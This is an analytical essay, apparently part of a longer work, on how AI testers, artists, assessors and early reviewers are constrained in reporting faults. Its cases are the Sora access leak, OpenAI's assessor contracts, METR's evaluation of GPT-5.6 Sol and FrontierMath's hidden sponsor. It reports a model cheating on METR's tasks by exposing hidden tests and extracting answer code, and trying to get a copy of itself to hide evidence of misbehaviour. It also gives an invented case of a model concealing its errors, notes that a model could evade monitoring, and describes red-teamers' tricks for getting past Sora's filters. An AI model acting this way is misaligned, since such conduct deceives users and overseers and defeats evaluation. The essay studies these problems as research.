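Unlike the people who complained about Bing's chatbot in India, who had apparently signed nothing, the artists who tried out Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in 2024 had agreed to keep its development confidential. On 26 November about 20 people, most or all of them from this group of artists, protested against OpenAI by giving the public access to the unreleased model. They objected to how the company treated artists and did not accuse it of hiding a fault in Sora.

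### The early-access programme

Sora makes short videos from written descriptions and can also alter or extend existing images and clips. When OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, it gave access to red-teamers to look for harms, and to visual artists, designers and film-makers to advise on making it useful for creative work. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), released with the finished product in December, more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. That averages roughly 1,700 requests each, so many of them probably knew the model well.

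OpenAI benefited a good deal from this. The artists explained that a visible watermark interfered with their work, and the company decided to let paying users download videos without one. OpenAI also included the artists' requests in the tests it used to set its safety filters.

The only public descriptions of the artists' terms seem to come from people who disagree about them. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI said after the leak that artists had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details during development, and had no other duties. In return they got free access, and a few could also win an internal competition and have their films screened.

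The protesters wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". If so, the invitation was misleading, because the artists were early-access partners and OpenAI had a separate red team, with members in nine countries. The company credits 20 individuals for the red-teaming, and none of them is a named signatory of the protest letter.

### Three hours on Hugging Face

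The group, which called itself PR Puppets, put a page on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, where visitors could type in a description and get back a high-definition clip of up to ten seconds. The page sent the description to OpenAI's servers with login details that the servers accepted, and the servers made the clip. Tibor Blaho, an AI developer who examined the page's code, worked this out the same day, according to The Decoder.

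OpenAI ended the leak after about three hours by suspending access for every artist in the programme. Visitors had made 217 videos by then, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the organisers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman (2024) that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this" (*OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

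The artists did not leak Sora's code, though some news outlets, including Artnet News, reported that they had. The model never left OpenAI. Goldman points out that a leak of the code and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would have been far more damaging. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it indefinitely, and the developer can't take it back. Blaho learned a little about the product from the page, such as that Sora came in several versions and that the page was probably using a faster one called "turbo".

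### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The page also carried an open letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. They objected that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that the competition offered a few of them a reward tiny compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. They wrote that artists needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any output. They concluded that the programme was mostly "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using artists to persuade the public that Sora was good for art.

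They were not against AI in art, and said OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they were. They urged artists to try open-source video tools, but acknowledged that many lack the hardware or skill to run them.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of exploitation, since an unhappy artist could stop, but a weaker one to the complaint about pay. People can volunteer for work that ought to be paid, and in the same statement OpenAI credited hundreds of artists with shaping Sora's development. The published versions of the reply do not mention the approval of outputs.

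This complaint bears most on whether these artists could have acted as witnesses. A user can describe a chatbot's disturbing answer fairly well in words, but with a video generator the clip itself is the evidence, so a company that approves every clip also decides whether the public sees the bad ones. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors raise a similar problem. But the company had respectable reasons to want control. An artist might have posted a clip that copied a film character or showed a real person in an invented scene, and OpenAI would have taken the blame for a product it had not finished.

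Elwes and colleagues also did not claim that OpenAI had ever blocked a clip for showing a fault or had banned criticism. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reported that the leakers accused the company of "forcing its testers to only share positive feedback", which goes well beyond what they wrote in the letter.

Decent evidence supports the complaint about publicity. In March 2024 OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), a post of first impressions, quoted enthusiastic remarks from film-makers in the programme. On the day of the public release, the company published *Minne Atairu & Sora* (2024), a profile of an artist who used the model. Between the two posts, as Goldman notes, people outside the programme had seen only occasional demonstration videos. Companies often quote happy customers, and OpenAI did write in the system card's acknowledgements that taking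 part in testing was not an endorsement of its plans or policies. But few people who saw the promotional posts would have seen that statement.

### Artists who disagreed

The roughly 20 people involved would make up about 7 per cent of the 300 in the programme, but the true share may be lower because some of them may never have been testers. Elwes later attributed the protest to "artists and activists" and said an anonymous "hacktivist" was one of the two people who had facilitated the letter.

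One artist who did not join the protest rebutted it in detail in *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), published in the Italian design magazine Domus. The writer shared many of the protesters' views but thought OpenAI's terms were "more than fair", because artists got a remarkable tool free and ahead of other professionals, with no duty to report bugs or promote the company. The competition's prizes were low, at around $1,500, but entry was optional, and the writer had entered. The writer added that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months and pulled out only a few weeks before the release.

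The Domus writer had an interest too, and disclosed it. OpenAI had paid for the writer's travel and exhibited their work, which was excellent exposure for someone not very famous. Such benefits don't make the account wrong, but they help explain why so few artists might want to fall out with the company, even if they agreed with some of the letter.

The two accounts conflict on approval. The Domus writer recalls being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property rights, but according to the letter, every output needed OpenAI's approval. The rule may have changed during the nine months, OpenAI may have approved clips so readily that some artists hardly noticed the step, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

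Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024) quotes André Allen Anjos, a musician in the programme, as saying that most of the artists were "excited about being involved", but his NDA limited how much he could say. This makes it hard to know what the other 280 or so thought, because specific criticism would be much more likely than general enthusiasm to touch on something confidential.

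### What happened to the protesters and to Sora

OpenAI does not appear to have sued anyone, although the group had taken a legal risk by breaking confidentiality. They declined to tell Artnet News whether they were worried about repercussions. Elwes writes that they had chosen to "burn their tokens", giving up their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme. The suspension also cut off every artist who had not protested, so at least for a while it mostly penalised bystanders.

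In his 9 December account, Elwes emphasized copyright more than the letter had. He asked why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs was not off limits to OpenAI. He called the leak an act of "techno-activist resistance", meant to make the use of artists for training data, research and publicity seem less normal, and to push artists away from corporate AI. In *Refusing to build another highstreet*, an essay for the same website, the artist Constant Dullaart acknowledged that the group had released only access to the model, not the model itself, and saw the act's value in its symbolism. Both men describe the leak as a protest rather than an attempt to warn the public about a dangerous product.

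OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users that same day, 13 days after the leak. Nothing public suggests that the protest changed the release date or the terms for later testers. *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that the company at first kept most users from depicting people. OpenAI also did not offer Sora in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

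OpenAI later loosened its limits on depicting people. In September 2025 it launched Sora 2 with an app that let users put themselves into short videos. That November the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw it, accusing the company of rushing out an unsafe product and disregarding people's rights to their own likeness, according to Fortune (2025). By then anyone could watch the app's videos, so the group did not need an insider's account of them.

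In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close Sora, which was then using a lot of scarce computing power. An artist who had worked with Sora wrote in Domus' *Sora's shutdown shows we no longer own our creative tools* (2026) that regular users had known for months that its videos were less coherent and harder to control than those of its rivals. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that by October the company was planning to bring the model back.

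### Whether the leak exposed a failure

The leak made public the terms on which OpenAI gave artists access to Sora, but it does not seem to have revealed any defect in the model or failure of its safeguards. Elwes and colleagues mentioned concern about "how the tool is shaping up", but named no fault. The visitors who made the 217 videos were mostly impressed. The most lurid clip TheWrap mentions showed a drug-fuelled techno club.

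If anything, the artists thought OpenAI was too careful. Elwes described the programme as "safety taped" and full of legal and creative limitations. The Domus writer, who disagreed with him on much else, complained that some filters were so strict that they blocked harmless images. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the programme, writing that artists would need more flexibility around some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allows.

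Sora's safeguards had weaknesses while the artists were using it, and the public learned of them from OpenAI. OpenAI's red-teamers tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024, about 70 times as many as visitors to the leaked page made. They found that setting a request in a medical scene or a fantasy world could get sexual content past the filters, until OpenAI added further protections. They also found that a tester could make many clips, pick the most worrying one, and feed it back into Sora's editing tools to produce material that no single request could have produced. Testers could turn harmless uploads into violent, erotic or deceptive videos in much the same way.

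OpenAI published all this in the system card, along with some results for the finished safeguards. About 2.4 per cent of roughly 200 test requests for nudity or suggestive content still got through. A program for spotting children in uploaded pictures missed 34 of 1,589 realistic images. The company gave no figures for how often the red-teamers' tricks worked before or after the repairs, so readers cannot check how well the repairs worked. Still, the system card is a much more useful account of what could go wrong with Sora than anything that came out of the leak.

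Neither the Domus article nor Elwes' account reports a hidden danger. This is some evidence that the artists knew of none, though they may have seen failures that they kept to themselves. The protesters had already broken their agreement publicly, so they had little reason to hide any scandal they knew of. The duty of confidentiality, as OpenAI described it, also covered only the development phase, and three days after the release the Domus writer was openly discussing the terms and the prize money. The two accounts are weaker evidence that no danger existed, because no one had asked the artists to look for one, and people who want to make a film will usually rephrase a blocked request rather than study why the filter blocked it.

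### Leaking access and leaking findings

A tester can leak access, which lets uninvited people use a model, or leak findings, which shows the public what the model did in tests.

When a leaker shares access to a model, strangers can test it themselves instead of trusting the leaker's account, and the company can't easily dismiss what they see as one person's misunderstanding. Such access to the "safety" version of GPT-4 would have settled whether it failed as Labenz described. But strangers with a few hours and a long queue will mostly try whatever is fun. They are unlikely to find a fault that takes dozens of attempts to bring out, and they can't go back to check once the company revokes the login.

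A page or two of findings can summarize months of skilled work. Findings can also cover things that access to the model wouldn't reveal, such as whether the tester reported the fault and what the company did about it. They remain available after the company shuts the model off. But readers may not know whether they are genuine, as with Gupta's posts about Bing. A finding that includes the exact request is better because others can try it once the model is public.

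The possible harms differ as well. Someone who leaks access cannot control what strangers do with it. OpenAI's red-teamers were still testing Sora's safeguards on the day of the leak, so visitors may have been using filters with flaws that the company had not yet fixed. No reported harm came of the leak. With a more dangerous model, the same act could be reckless. For instance, if Labenz had leaked access to the first version of GPT-4 he tested, he would have given the public a model with no safeguards.

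Leaked findings can also do damage, especially a working jailbreak, and that damage doesn't end when the company revokes a login. But the leaker can report the failure and leave out the dangerous details, which isn't possible when leaking access. If a tester knows that a company is hiding a failure, leaking the finding will therefore almost always inform people better and keep them safer than leaking access. The main exception would be a fairly harmless model whose maker flatly denies the fault.

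The PR Puppets had no such finding, and access did help their protest. A working link to Sora showed that at least some of them were insiders, and it drew far more attention than an open letter about unpaid work probably would have by itself. According to Tech.co, The Washington Post called the protest unusual because companies tightly control feedback from early testers and harsh criticism rarely becomes public.

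But the link did not help anyone judge what the group wrote. Whether OpenAI approved every clip depends on the wording of an agreement and how the company's staff applied it, and nobody could learn either by making a ten-second video. The group does not appear to have published the agreement. Publishing it would not have exposed anyone to an unfinished model, would have given the other artists less reason to fear losing their access, and would have done much to settle the dispute with the Domus writer.

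## OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors

The argument over Sora depended partly on an agreement that outsiders could not read, but OpenAI has since published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. They appeared on 19 November 2025 in an appendix to the company's post on external testing, and they give a rough idea of what an assessor such as METR or Apollo Research may reveal about a failure, and when. The excerpts predate the terms that OpenAI agreed with embedded assessors a year later.

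### What the assessors sign

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", and they seem to come from at least two contracts. Two passages use the term "Supplier" for the assessor, while another uses "Researcher" and has different legal vocabulary throughout. An assessor may have signed only one version, and the researcher terms give more freedom to publish than the supplier terms.

An assessor on supplier terms may use its work non-commercially for research, teaching and academic publication, but can't reveal confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in advance. Before "any publication or disclosure" of the work, the assessor must submit the text to OpenAI for review and get written approval. The excerpt contains no exception for tests of publicly available models, no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no list of acceptable grounds for refusal.

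OpenAI treats its unreleased models and everything they produce as confidential. A version or snapshot counts as unreleased if the general public can't use it on the day the assessor proposes to publish. Once OpenAI launches a model, this restriction no longer covers findings about the launched version, but it still covers findings about unreleased versions.

The assessor's own work is confidential too. The excerpts do not define "Supplier Work Product", but the term presumably includes test results, notes and draft reports. A biologist who describes in their own words how a model behaved must keep that description secret. In some contracts OpenAI apparently also owns the work, since it "licenses back" the right to use it.

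The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an assessor whose report OpenAI blocked could not show anyone the clause responsible. OpenAI loosened this restriction a little by publishing the excerpts, because the duty of confidentiality does not cover information that becomes public through no fault of the assessor. The unpublished terms remain confidential, including any about penalties or disputes.

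Assessors on researcher terms have two freedoms that do not appear in the supplier excerpts. They may publish non-commercial research on the generally available version of a model without OpenAI's approval. Their duty of confidentiality also ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets, which they must protect for as long as they qualify as such. The excerpts do not specify who decides what counts as a trade secret. In law, the term usually means information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it. That would clearly cover a training method, but might not cover a model's undesirable behavior.

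The researcher terms also allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the assessor must try to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception helps an assessor who receives a subpoena but not one who goes to a regulator unasked, because nobody has required that disclosure. Whistleblower laws may override this restriction, but the excerpts contain no exception for whistleblowers.

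### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says that the agreements let it share non-public information that assessors need, and that it reviews their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it approved.

The case for confidentiality is strongest when assessors test a model without its safeguards, because a careless report could help someone get the same behaviour out of the public version. Accuracy is a weaker reason to let a developer block a report, because the developer can publish a reply if it thinks the report is mistaken, and a developer and its critic are especially likely to disagree about what is accurate. But a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw a false headline, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to want to see a draft, which it could do without having the power to block publication.

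OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its method for estimating the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in 2025. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

If OpenAI keeps its promise that payment never depends on results, an assessor can't lose its fee by finding a fault. But the promise appears in the post, not in the contract excerpts, and it doesn't cover whether OpenAI will hire the assessor again. METR takes no payment but still signs an NDA.

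### An invented example

In an invented case, a tester runs an unreleased OpenAI model 200 times on bookkeeping tasks. In 30 of the runs, the model makes a mistake, notices it and hides it from the user. That is 15 per cent, and the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is between about 11 and 21 per cent. The tester thinks accountants ought to know.

If OpenAI releases the exact version that a tester used, a tester on researcher terms can publish the results without asking. A tester on supplier terms still seems to need written approval, because the results are work product even though the model is no longer secret.

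The model's raw reasoning may be the tester's only evidence that it noticed its mistakes, and OpenAI gives that reasoning to some assessors but not to ordinary users. Even under the researcher terms, it is unclear from the excerpts whether the reasoning counts as a result of the public version. The cautious course would be to repeat the test with the public product, which could show that the model failed to mention its errors, but perhaps not that it knew about them.

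If OpenAI alters the model before release, the 30 runs come from a version the public never gets, and they stay confidential under either set of terms. The tester can still try the same tasks on the released version. If that version hides errors in 28 of 200 runs, a tester on researcher terms can publish the new figure and has lost very little. If it hides them in only two runs, OpenAI has probably fixed the fault, and accountants may not need to hear about the old version. But the model may instead have become better at hiding its errors, and the tester could not publish the earlier figure that would make readers suspicious. The excerpts also do not specify how much a model must change to count as a new version. Further training would surely be enough, but a new filter around the same model might not be.

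OpenAI sometimes changes a model between testing and release. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, announced scores of 76 and 88 per cent for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model at two levels of computing power. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the public model differed from the preview, so the high scores belonged to a version the public never received. ARC Prize may have worked under quite different terms, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding a bad result at the time. But a company with a right of approval can allow good results from an unreleased version to be published and block poor ones.

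If OpenAI never releases the model, perhaps because of this fault, the tester needs approval to publish under either set of terms. A tester on researcher terms who learned of the fault in June 2026 could publish without it in June 2028, unless OpenAI could call the finding a trade secret. The supplier excerpts contain no end date. The delay hardly matters if nobody uses the model, but it matters much more if the model is internal-only, because the company's staff might rely on it for years while nobody outside can repeat the test.

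The tester can always report a fault to OpenAI, and that may be enough to get it fixed. But the tester probably could not say publicly that they know of a fault they may not discuss, since this would also reveal something about a confidential model.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI gave its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to what it called "trusted partners", according to R&D World. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* explains that the American government had asked for a limited release. METR published its evaluation the same day. Because the general public could not yet use the model, METR's findings were still confidential under OpenAI's published terms. METR confirms that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

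OpenAI gave METR much better access than it had given METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, for GPT-4. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting the model up as a coding agent, and answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims.

METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR has the model attempt many tasks, from very short ones to ones many hours long, and fits a curve to the results. On that curve, the chance of success at a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon.

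But Sol often cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though its report doesn't give the rate.

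The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts. Under its usual rule, they count as failures and the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate passes 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the curve was poorly constrained. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

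Counting cheating runs as failures had changed the estimate much less for earlier models. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found 14 cheating runs out of 385, and counting them as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. For GPT-5.4, the same correction cut it from about 13 hours to 6, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For Sol, the uncorrected estimate is at least 23 times the corrected one.

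Sol may not be more prone to cheat in every setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute saw attempts to cheat in 12 per cent of its hacking tests, against 15 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.5. METR also warns that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible approach when a test breaks down, but it means that METR's most reassuring conclusion relied partly on information from the company whose model it was judging.

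OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. It added that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thought pre-release tests could never rule this out, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

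METR says in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had attached nearly the same footnote to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

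The evaluation is good evidence that OpenAI does not use its veto to suppress every embarrassing finding. OpenAI approved a report that called its flagship model an exceptional cheat, on the day it introduced that model to customers. But it had less to lose than this suggests, because it also admitted in its own system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. It is much less clear what OpenAI would have done if METR had judged the model too dangerous to release. An informal understanding is most likely to break down in such a case, and METR could not then have relied on the contract.

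On 9 July, OpenAI published the updated system card it had promised for the general release. The card includes a summary of METR's report, labelled as OpenAI's own, with a link to the original. The summary mentions the unusually high rate of cheating and says that METR did not trust the measurement. It leaves out all three estimates and attributes the cheating to training that made the model more persistent. Six weeks earlier, in its playbook, OpenAI had used METR's work on GPT-5.4 to argue that a capability estimate is much more useful when readers can see how far it depends on disqualified successes. OpenAI did not conceal the figures, since readers can find them through the link, but the system card alone gives a milder account than METR's report.

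### The hidden sponsor of FrontierMath

The playbook also lists what an outside evaluation should disclose, such as the tasks, the budget and the checks for cheating, but the list omits who paid for the evaluation and who approved the text. METR volunteers this information at the top of its reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, failed to do so in 2024, partly because its contract with OpenAI forbade it.

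Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. Leading models solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored a little over 25 per cent, and on the same day Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had instructed Epoch AI not to disclose this until o3 was announced, as Fortune (2025) reported in January.

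The news spread through a contractor's post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. They had signed NDAs of their own and followed strict rules to prevent leaks, such as never emailing a problem, but OpenAI already had most of the problems and their solutions.

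Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. He added that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them, and not systematically. So OpenAI was responsible for the public not knowing sooner, but Epoch AI could have done more to inform its contributors.

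OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the delay, since competitors who learned that it was paying for hundreds of research-level problems might have guessed what its next model would be good at. But OpenAI also gained from the secrecy, because a record score looks more impressive on a test that seems unconnected to the company. And concern about competitors can't explain why Epoch AI, when it named its sponsor in December, still did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers.

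There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. It had promised Epoch AI not to, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI was then preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Several commenters on the post were less worried about training, and pointed out that a company can improve a model by testing many versions against a benchmark without training on it.

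The contract kept secret Epoch AI's financial tie to OpenAI, whose o3 model topped Epoch's benchmark. This concealed a conflict of interest rather than a failure of o3, but readers needed to know about it to judge how far to trust the score.

### How much time testers had

Assessors also need enough time to find faults. In April 2025, a few days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to just days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

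The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the other complaints. People involved said they lacked resources and that the tests had become less thorough. A former technical employee thought it bad practice to test checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further. OpenAI replied that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had sped up the work. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

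METR supported part of the criticism. It wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

The drop from six months to days is misleading, though. Six months was the whole period of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, and the red-teamers whom Murgia interviewed each spent only 10 to 40 hours on the model in that time. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the testing times that developers and assessors have published, and spot-checked the results. For OpenAI's recent models they include:

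| Model | Release | Assessor | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

On these figures, METR got more time in 2025 than in 2024. Other assessors may have fared worse, possibly including the people who spoke to the Financial Times. Testing had also become more demanding. OpenAI's system card for o3 reports METR's estimate that the model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half. By November, METR was giving GPT-5.1-Codex-Max projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. Three weeks in 2025 may therefore have allowed less thorough testing than one week in 2024.

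The number of days is also a poor measure of how much time an assessor could use. According to METR's published diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. It collected its main results after the warning, so much of the earlier work was wasted.

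The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of this kind. GPT-5 just meets that standard if the count starts when METR first got access, four weeks before the release. Assessors had far less time with every other model in the table.

Google DeepMind gave testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro "a number of weeks" in early 2024, according to miclchen's list. They could send the model questions but not look inside it. The list has no entries for Meta or xAI. However, it omits every test whose length the developer or assessor did not publish, so these companies may well have allowed as much time as OpenAI. xAI has given METR access to models and free usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. These sources don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI require assessors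 to get permission before publishing.

Some assessors are not publicly known. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of developers, *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company wrote that it preferred not to disclose which organisations it used for evaluations. Journalists and regulators can't question a tester they can't identify, even if the contract allows the tester to speak.

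## Business customers and reviewers with early access

Developers keep some of their assessors secret but usually advertise their early business customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it brought on stage the chief executive of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model was skilled at hacking, and named eleven of them as launch partners.

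Early-access partners may notice faults that tests miss, but a company that sells something built on the model loses money if the model looks bad.

### What partners gain and what they could lose

An early-access partner can adapt its product to a new model before its competitors do and offer the model to customers on launch day. It may also influence the model, as the artists did when they persuaded OpenAI to drop the visible watermark from Sora's paid downloads. And it gets publicity from appearing in the launch.

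Some partners also get cheaper access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme through which the company shares Mythos Preview. The programme offers participants a total of up to $100 million in free use. At the normal price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $125 per million written, that would pay for the model to write 800 billion tokens. An even split among the 50 or so initial partners would give each about $2 million, which would matter far more to a small software project than to Apple.

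A partner that criticises the developer in public puts all this at risk. The contract doesn't have to forbid criticism, because the developer can leave the partner out of the next preview. There is little public evidence that developers punish critics this way, but they clearly could. OpenAI reportedly cut off one business customer, Cursor, for another reason. According to YouTube Summaries, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of videos, the software developer Theo Browne said in a video that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor because SpaceX had bought the company. Cursor's customers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts. A machine-written summary is weak evidence, but if this one is right, a company that shared OpenAI's stage in 2025 later lost its supply of OpenAI's models.

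Cursor also has reasons to be honest. Its customers can try a new model within minutes, and will trust Cursor less if it recommends a poor one. Cursor also competes with OpenAI, as the blogger Meyer points out, so it has some reason to play down OpenAI's achievements.

A larger problem is that the developer chooses who speaks at the launch. Suppose it gives 20 businesses a preview of a mediocre model, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of being delighted. The developer can then find three delighted customers about 96 per cent of the time. With an excellent model that delights 80 per cent of businesses, it can almost always find three. Three happy customers therefore barely help viewers tell a mediocre model from an excellent one, even if all three are sincere.

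### Private complaints and public praise

A business that finds a fault during a preview will normally tell the developer, which is often the best way to get it fixed. A private report can include the customer's own code or data, which the customer would never publish. The developer also has a strong reason to listen before launch, when a repair is cheaper and less embarrassing.

A private complaint doesn't help other customers if the developer launches the model anyway. OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft never reached the people who used the new Bing, and Labenz told only OpenAI about the fraud prompt that kept working on GPT-4. In such cases the partner doesn't lie to anyone, but the public hears only the praise because the complaints go to the developer.

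Preview agreements with business partners are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many forbid partners to publish benchmark results or require them to help with publicity. Anthropic has published its publicity terms for a different group, people who submit something they built with Claude in the hope that the company will feature it. These users keep ownership of their work and let Anthropic "publish, display, share, and distribute" their description, screenshots and video, and trim the video if necessary.

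These terms are reasonable for a voluntary showcase, but they still produce a flattering picture because people will submit projects that worked and not ones they abandoned. A preview partner's terms are probably stricter, since the model is still secret. OpenAI's published contracts with assessors require its approval to publish any test results from an unreleased model, and business customers are unlikely to have more freedom.

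### The GPT-5 launch

The best account of how OpenAI treated its early reviewers comes from Willison (2025), the developer whose blog had collected early complaints about the new Bing. OpenAI invited him to its headquarters a couple of weeks before the launch, along with the developers Claire Vo, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang and Theo Browne. Willison had to sign an NDA and a waiver that let OpenAI use video of him. The five then spent a couple of hours trying the new models while a professional crew filmed them for a video that OpenAI released on YouTube. He describes this as paid time, and his wording suggests that the arrangement was the same for all five.

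On the day of the launch, Willison told his readers about the NDA, the waiver and the payment. He called GPT-5 "my new favorite model" and found that it rarely made mistakes on the tasks he cared about, but he also wrote that it was not a dramatic departure from other language models. Readers who knew about the payment could decide how far to discount his praise, and he would have had little to take back later.

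Browne, who makes videos about programming and AI, was far more enthusiastic. The blog post *Don't learn the wrong lesson* recounts that he loved GPT-5, but many other people hated it and some called him a shill. He then made what the post calls "basically an apology video that isn't really an apology". He said the GPT-5 that OpenAI released was not the same as the one he had tested.

He may well have been right. OpenAI had changed o3 between its preview and its release, and ordinary ChatGPT users could not see which model was answering them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Sam Altman promised to start displaying this a few days after the launch. Someone who tried the strongest version at OpenAI's office could easily have had a better experience than someone whose question went to a weaker one.

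But Browne may also have overrated the model after a short trial and then looked for an excuse. Outsiders can't settle this, because they have no access to the version he used. Early reviews generally have this weakness, because testing the public version can't disprove a reviewer's praise or criticism of a preview.

*Don't learn the wrong lesson* argues that people should never make extremely confident claims of this kind. It expresses disappointment that Browne seemed to conclude instead that being genuine wasn't worth the abuse. The abuse does matter, because it gives reviewers a reason to be careful with praise when OpenAI's goodwill also gives them a reason to be careful with criticism. A reviewer who feels both pressures may say little that is useful.

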